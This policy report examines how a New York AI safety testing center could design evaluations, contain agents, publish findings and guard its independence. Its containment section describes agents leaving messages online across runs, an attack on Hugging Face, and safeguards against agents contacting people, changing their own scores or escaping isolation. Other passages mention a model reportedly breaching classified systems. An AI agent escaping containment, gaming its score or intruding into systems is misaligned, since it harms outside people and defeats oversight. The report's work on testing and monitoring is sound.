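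Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of runs, m is the number of versions of each job, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If all ten versions of each job give the same result, the runs are equivalent to 30 independent runs and the bound is about 10%. The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no leaks, so it has to use earlier tests to estimate it or make the jobs more varied.

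The ChatGPT Health evaluation collected 960 responses from only 60 patient descriptions. If ρ were 0.5 there too, the responses would be worth about 113 independent ones. The design worked well for testing how a single detail changes the advice, but the results are not equivalent to results from 960 different patients.

Runs can also affect each other directly. In the UK institute's July test, agents found messages that earlier agents had left online. The center should reset accounts, files and memory between runs.

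Even a well-measured failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Leaking one address and leaking a hospital's entire database each count as one failure in 300, so the center should describe the worst failures separately.

### Tests that need a developer's agreement

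Testing a closed model before release, or with its safeguards reduced, requires the developer's permission and more skill than an ordinary product test. The team needs engineers who can get the best performance from an unfamiliar model in a few days, and specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that sounds impressive but is wrong.

A secrecy agreement carries a legal risk. Federal export rules generally exempt research that a university is free to publish, so if the center let a developer block publication, it could lose that exemption and need a license before some foreign students could work on the project. The rules still let a sponsor check a draft for its own confidential information, so the center could safely offer developers this review.

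#### What a strong biology trial takes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that illustrates how much work a serious test of biological risk requires. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that modeled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

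Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. They had to choose from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The people judging the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and an ethics board had approved it. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours for the whole group. At a hypothetical $25 an hour, their pay alone would be about $566,000.

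Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

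The trial provides good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no important help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance would have required about 315 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

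Participants also began the trial with models such as OpenAI's o3 and got GPT-5 partway through. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The models in the trial often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, a mistake a better model might avoid. The study also provides little evidence about trained biologists or about AI systems connected to automated laboratory equipment.

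New York's universities probably have the laboratories and biologists to repeat this trial, at least on a smaller scale. But the trial's participants used models with safety classifiers switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. The center could use open-weight models instead, or run short trials of single steps, which would cost less and finish before the models were out of date.

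### Tests that need the national government

Test questions about weapons can be classified. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. A physicist at Cornell who wrote an accurate enough test question could get into legal trouble without ever having seen a classified document.

Only a national government can offer its own classified networks as targets. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him about such a test. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly broke into almost all the classified systems tested within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The account was secondhand, and no agency had publicly confirmed it.

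#### When a finding becomes a national security matter

A test can also begin as ordinary research and end with a finding that the researchers can't safely handle alone. Recent work on AI and cryptography produced both ordinary and much more sensitive findings. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic's model found the improved attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The lead researcher was not a specialist in that kind of cryptography. Anthropic could publish its method because the attack did not affect any system in use, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

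The findings that became public in December were more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

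*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On December 7, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the NSA was considering limits on such research. It is unclear whether any limits would apply to universities.

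The New York center could afford a project like the HAWK study, but it would struggle to handle a discovery like those announced in December. It would have to identify the exposed systems, warn their operators in a sensible order, and keep the method secret while the operators made repairs. That would be hard for a network of researchers on many campuses, led by a public university subject to records requests.

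Nobody can know before a test how serious its results will be, so the center needs a plan before it starts. It could agree with CAISI and the NSA on whom to call, at very little cost. It could then require researchers who find a practical attack on a system in use to stop, limit the number of copies and make that call.

Intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports. The companies reply that people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their argument is strong for proposed schemes like HAWK, which nobody depends on yet, but weaker for an automated search for attacks on encryption that banks use every day. The center should leave that search to people who can keep the results secret.

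### Keeping agents contained

Asking a chatbot medical questions needs little special protection, but testing an agent that can run commands or send messages needs more. The UK institute's July incident shows how badly such a test can go. The center should have five protections in place before it runs its first agent test.

The agent's machine should be on an isolated network, with no connection to the internet or to the university's other computers. The team can put the software an agent is likely to need on a local server and build imitation websites for the agent to visit. If a test requires the internet, the team should allow access only to specific addresses. Isolation makes a test less realistic, and a model may detect it, but that is usually better than risking harm to people outside the test.

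The agent should receive passwords and keys only for accounts made for the test, with a low spending limit and an automatic expiry. It should not be able to read the test answers, change its own score or reach another agent's files.

**Live monitoring.** Software should watch the agent's commands during the run and pause it if it tries to contact a person, create an account or send data outside the test environment. Reading the log a week later can help explain the damage but can't prevent it. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

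**Each run needs a named person who can stop it.** Arranging this is harder for New York than for an institute with a single office, because the computer may be in Buffalo, the engineer in Ithaca and the director in New York City. An agent can also work all night, so someone on duty must be able to cut the machine off without first asking a professor, the developer or a committee. The team should practice doing it.

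The testing team should tell Empire AI's operators and the university's security staff before a risky test. If an agent affects someone outside the test, that person needs to know quickly which accounts and files it used and what to check for. The RAISE Act's reporting deadlines apply to developers, not to university researchers testing models, so the center should set its own deadline, perhaps 24 hours, and announce it.

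The center should also restrict access to any open-weight model it has retrained to help with crimes, and delete the model when the work is finished.

### Shared tools

The center doesn't have to write all its testing software. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives the model each task and any tools it needs, and a "scorer" that grades the result. The same test can run on a closed model through its API or on an open-weight model on the center's own computers. Inspect can run an agent's commands in a container, isolated from the rest of the machine, and it logs what the agent does. A companion collection has ready-made versions of many published tests.

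The Princeton group's software for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard does a similar job. It can run tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for a large evaluation from weeks to hours. Testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks typically costs about $800 in fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

With tools like these, a small team could run its first tests within weeks of starting. Its staff would still have to choose which risks are worth testing and work out why an agent failed. A container doesn't completely isolate an agent, particularly if someone has left the container's internet connection on. If every testing body uses the same software, a single bug can make all their results wrong in the same way.

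### Whether New York would only repeat national work

CAISI already tests AI models, although Hochul launched the center by arguing that New York was leading "while the federal government fails to act" (quoted by Slashdot). VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models, more thoroughly than the public knows, and that it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. That seems unfair to CAISI, but if even CAISI lacks the skill and staff, a new state center has little chance of doing better on the same tests.

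Duplication also has drawbacks. Experienced evaluation engineers are scarce, and those New York hires might otherwise have worked for CAISI. Developers have to supervise each outside team that tests an unreleased model. A state test that is worse than the national one could confuse people by giving them a second, different score.

The best reply is that tests contain mistakes, and other people often find them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in the Princeton leaderboard, whose creators are leading advocates of more rigorous agent testing. Such errors are easy to miss because a total that counts a fee twice still looks plausible. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced all three errors and disclosed them within five weeks. On a different benchmark, correcting the grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

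This reply is stronger because much federal testing is secret. Outsiders can't repeat tests that the NSA doesn't acknowledge or find mistakes in reports that CAISI hasn't published. The center could start with a public report, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could download the model, run it on different tasks in the same subjects, and see whether it still appears to be eight months behind the American models. The result would be interesting if it differed from CAISI's estimate and would make that estimate more credible if it matched.

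National institutes also have little reason to study harms that matter mainly in one state. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot was telling businesses they could break the law, for instance by taking a share of their workers' tips. CAISI is unlikely to test whether a chatbot correctly answers questions about New York's housing rules, or whether an agent can handle the state's benefit forms in Spanish. Outside evaluators do study AI's effects on society, but coverage is uneven. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) identifies gaps in evaluations by both developers and outsiders.

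The objection is still convincing for one kind of test. If CAISI and the UK institute are already checking whether an unreleased model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a third team with less time and experience would probably add little. New York would do better to lend them a specialist and spend its testing money on products its residents already use.

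## Publishing results and getting them acted on

The developer is usually best placed to act on a problem found in testing, because it can retrain the model or strengthen its filters without waiting for a government. Officials matter most when the developer disputes the finding or ignores it.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | New York center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually hears first | The developer | The developer, for flaws in American products | Not announced |
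| Developer's time to respond | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |
| What the public gets | Methods, combined trends, some reports on named models | Detailed reports, mainly on Chinese models | Nothing yet |
| Who can act if the developer won't | Nobody with powers specific to advanced models | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The attorney general, if the developer broke the RAISE Act |

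Telling the developer first makes sense when testers have found a way past a model's safeguards, because publishing the method would help attackers. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software have the same problem, and many give the company 90 days to fix them before publishing. That is a long time for an AI model, since the developer may have released a successor by then, but it may be too short to fix a flaw that comes from training.

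The New York center could set two deadlines in advance, perhaps two weeks for a developer to correct factual errors in a draft and up to 90 days to repair a flaw that attackers could use. Without a deadline, a developer can delay a report indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more discussion. Outsiders then can't tell whether the testers found nothing or are still waiting for a reply.

### What the center could do for New York officials

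The center is to work with DIGIT "at the state's request," but no public agreement specifies how many frameworks it will review, how quickly, or whether the reviews will be public. The act requires companies to publish their frameworks on their own websites, so the center can start reading them as soon as they appear, without waiting for a request. Companies must send their frameworks to DIGIT only if it adopts a rule requiring that, although Hell Gate wrote that they will submit them to the state.

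DIGIT hired its first full-time employee only in September, so it may not have anyone with time to study a long technical review. A one-page list of the claims that failed a test would probably be more useful.

Findings can also influence new laws. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* lists providing objective evidence for policy decisions among the center's duties. Slashdot quoted Tom Secunda, the center's main donor, as saying it would "give public officials evidence they can use." In September Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch," Spangler reported. The center could test whether agents stop when an operator tells them to, and legislators could use the results without proving that any company broke the law.

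### When a test contradicts a published claim

In an invented example, a large developer publishes a framework in January 2027 claiming that its safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons, even when the wording hides their purpose. It also promises to test those safeguards every month. In March, with the developer's permission, the center sends the public product 400 disguised requests. The product answers 60 of them, so it has blocked only 85%.

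The legal evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. For weapons, the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires expert-level help, and chemists who read the 60 answers find it in only 22. Nine of those repeat textbook material, and the act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form. That leaves 13 answers, or 3.25% of the requests. If the true rate were 1% and the requests were independent, the chance of getting 13 or more such answers would be less than 1 in 1,000. The claim therefore looks wrong even on a reading that favors the company.

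The center first writes to the developer, giving the version it tested, the dates and some examples. The developer may answer that it measured the 99% figure on other requests, or with an earlier version. It may also repair the filter, and then most people would consider the matter closed. It would be worse if the developer deleted the claim from its framework without repairing the filter, though anyone who keeps old copies of the frameworks could spot this.

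#### Getting the finding to court

If the developer does nothing, the center can take its results to DIGIT. The act requires DIGIT to provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but a test that harmed nobody isn't such an incident, and DIGIT may choose not to review the public's reports. DIGIT can impose penalties for registration violations and unpaid charges but not for false claims about safety, so it would have to refer the case to the attorney general. The center could also write to her directly.

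The attorney general's new AI unit is in her office's Economic Justice Division, as James wrote in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026). To win a penalty over the false claim, the unit would have to show that the company is a large frontier developer and that its statement about catastrophic risk, or how it manages that risk, was materially false or misleading. Under the New York State Senate's text, the company's defense would require both good faith and reasonableness, so the state can defeat it by disproving either one. The text does not specify which side has the burden of proof.

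The center's results from March are weak evidence of what the company knew in January. The company's own tests from December would be much better evidence. If they covered disguised requests and the safeguards blocked 99.4%, the claim was probably reasonable when the company made it. If the company had tested only plainly worded requests, it had no basis for its claim about disguised ones, even if it sincerely believed it. And if its engineers had measured a block rate of 90%, it could hardly argue that it acted in good faith. The center can't subpoena these records, but the attorney general can, under the state's older laws against fraud and deceptive business practices.

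The center's letter could still help the state's case. After receiving it, the company would find it harder to argue that repeating the same claim in its next transparency report was reasonable. This is a good reason for the center to put its findings in writing, with dates and enough detail for the company to check them.

The promise of monthly tests may be easier to enforce than the 99% claim. The good-faith exception applies to false statements, not to a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If the company's records show that nobody ran a test in February, the attorney general does not have to argue about what anyone believed or use the center's 400 requests.

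Even if the state won, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $1 million, and the act would not let the court take the product off the market. Publishing the result might therefore put more pressure on the company than the lawsuit would. The center should not rely on DIGIT to publish its results, because DIGIT's first annual report is not due until 2028 and doesn't have to mention the center's work, though DIGIT may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

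California's attorney general could use the center's evidence from the same test, since developers will probably publish one framework for both states. California's SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, with a similar good-faith exception.

### The undisclosed federal testing framework

The federal government has kept even the rules of its voluntary testing program secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized the framework in August without publishing it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), then sued. The government initially released 132 pages of records, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that almost nobody knew what was in the framework itself.

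According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), Protect Democracy had narrowed its request by mid-September to four kinds of records: the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the names of its "trusted partners," and the terms on which AI companies take part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

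The list of withheld records shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it under three FOIA exemptions, for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged communications within the government. It also said it could not separate out any part for release.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A description of its cyber tests could help someone prepare a model to pass them, and officials need to discuss drafts frankly. But some of the seven pages could probably be released without harm, including any that explain how a company joins or how long a review lasts. A judge may still order the government to release some of the pages.

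The four defendants are two White House offices, the Treasury Department, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Neither NIST nor CAISI is a defendant, so the refusal is not direct evidence of how CAISI handles its own reports.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The same argument applies to those who test AI. UK AISI does better here because it publishes many of its methods and its software. It also published its report on the July incident one week after stopping the runs, although the report embarrassed the institute.

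### How independent the three bodies are

Hochul calls the New York center's testing independent, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department." A testing body can be independent of AI developers, elected officials or its donors, but none of the three bodies compared here is fully independent of all these groups.

#### Developers

The New York center is in some ways the freest from developers' influence, because no developer is known to have promised it access to an unreleased model, which the developer could later withhold. The national institutes depend on developers' cooperation for much of their best work. METR's researchers admitted that a similar concern about keeping developers' cooperation had affected how they wrote their report on OpenAI.

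The center's researchers may also have ties to developers. AI professors often consult for them, own their shares, accept research money from them or send them graduates. Current shares and consulting fees are more of a concern than old jobs. Jeannette Wing, the interim co-director from Columbia, was a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research until 2017, long before anyone planned the center, and that is useful experience for a director. People who have never worked with a developer often don't know how to test its models well, which is also a good reason for UK AISI to hire from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

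#### Elected officials

CAISI has the least protection from politicians. The commerce secretary sets its duties and, according to PBS News, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Unlike a formal change, an informal one leaves outsiders guessing about who can delay or rewrite a report.

The administration could reply that elected officials are accountable for national security decisions, and that testers have more influence if the White House hears from them quickly. CAISI did publish a finding that favored DeepSeek on cost, but that was in May, months before the reported change.

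British ministers have similar control over UK AISI, and they also want AI companies to invest in the country. The government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI cover the use of AI in public services as well as security research, and the one with OpenAI also mentions possible investment in data centers. A minister hoping for a new data center might prefer to delay publishing a bad test result. The main defense of the arrangement is that ministers answer to Parliament, whose committees can question them about the institute, and that civil servants must give impartial advice.

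In New York, the governor proposes the budget and appoints 15 of SUNY's 18 trustees, with the state senate's consent. She used the center's launch to criticize the Trump administration and the technology companies, News 12 reported. But the state wants to profit from AI as well as restrain it, which Hell Gate calls an "uneasy honeytrap dynamic." Finding a serious fault in a product that state agencies use, or in one from a company planning to build in New York, would test the center's independence.

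Tenure protects professors well if they publish an unwelcome result. The full-time engineers the center most needs for testing would probably not have tenure, so their contracts should protect them. New York voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so she can sue a company even if the governor objects. Neither national institute can take its findings to an official who is that independent and has a law to enforce against AI developers.

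#### Donors

The national institutes rely mainly on public money, while more than half of the New York center's announced funding came from donors led by Secunda. He also chairs the board of Empire AI, which will supply the center's computing. Empire AI is a nonprofit corporation with its own bylaws, according to CNYBJ, a central New York business newspaper. The state named the corporation's first board in October 2024, according to SUNY.

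Secunda's roles as a donor to the center and chair of Empire AI's board would conflict if the center asked for a reserved share of Empire AI's machines, because Empire AI would have to choose between a project he paid for and other people's research. This could be unfair to a cancer researcher waiting for computing time, but it would not obviously bias the center's results. The greater risk to those results is that the center may hesitate to annoy its largest donor if it has no other lasting source of money.

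There is also a good case for the gift. Private money gives the center some protection from a future governor who dislikes its findings, and Secunda has supported testing from the start. Bloomberg, the company he co-founded, builds AI tools for finance but is not known to have trained a frontier model. The launch coverage does not name the other donors, so readers can't judge whether any of them has a large stake in a developer. The center could let readers check by publishing the donors' names and the terms of the gift, including any say the donors have over staff or research topics.

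### Rules on conflicts of interest

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees, including CAISI's staff, to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests. British civil servants must declare relevant interests. When the British government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead UK AISI's predecessor in 2023, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the most advanced models.

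New York's rules are more scattered. The state's ethics code covers Binghamton's employees, but researchers at Columbia, Cornell and the other private universities mostly follow their own employers' policies. State law requires nonprofit corporations to have a conflict-of-interest policy that bars directors from voting on matters in which they have an interest, so Empire AI should have one. The center has not announced a policy covering all of its more than 80 researchers.

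A single conflict-of-interest rule would be better than a different rule on every campus. The center could bar people from testing a developer if they own its shares or have taken money from it in the past three years, and list all remaining ties in each report. This would exclude some of the best-qualified people from some tests, but they could still advise the team if the report disclosed their ties. If a report listed no ties for a team of AI professors, readers would have reason to ask whether anyone had checked.

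### Working with other testers

National AI institutes already cooperate through an international network, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. In December 2025, the network took a new name that emphasizes measurement and evaluation. In its first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results.

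The New York center could do something similar with CAISI or UK AISI at little cost. Both bodies would run the same open-weight model on the same tasks, using UK AISI's free Inspect software, and then compare logs to find differences in their methods. If the model scored 62% in one body's test and 48% in the other's, the logs might show that one team had set a lower step limit.

The two institutes probably could not share everything. The owner of a private set of tasks might prefer to run them itself and send back only the scores. CAISI could not pass on a company's confidential information without the company's consent. Most cooperation would therefore involve open-weight models and products already on sale.

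The launch coverage and Binghamton's pages mention no contact between the center and either national institute, though there may have been private conversations. The network's members are national governments and the EU, so a state center is unlikely to get a seat of its own. Politics may make cooperation with CAISI harder, because Hochul and the administration are openly fighting over state AI laws. Contact between researchers should be easier, because NIST often works with universities. A joint paper, or a national institute's scientist on the center's advisory board, would be good evidence that cooperation had begun.

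Other states might benefit from the center's reports more than the national institutes would. At least 46 states have put someone in charge of their AI projects, but in a November survey of state technology officials, 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called a lack of staff a major challenge, according to StateScoop. Few states could test an AI agent before buying it to process benefit applications. If New York publishes its tasks and logs along with its scores, officials elsewhere could check whether the results apply to their own forms and rules.
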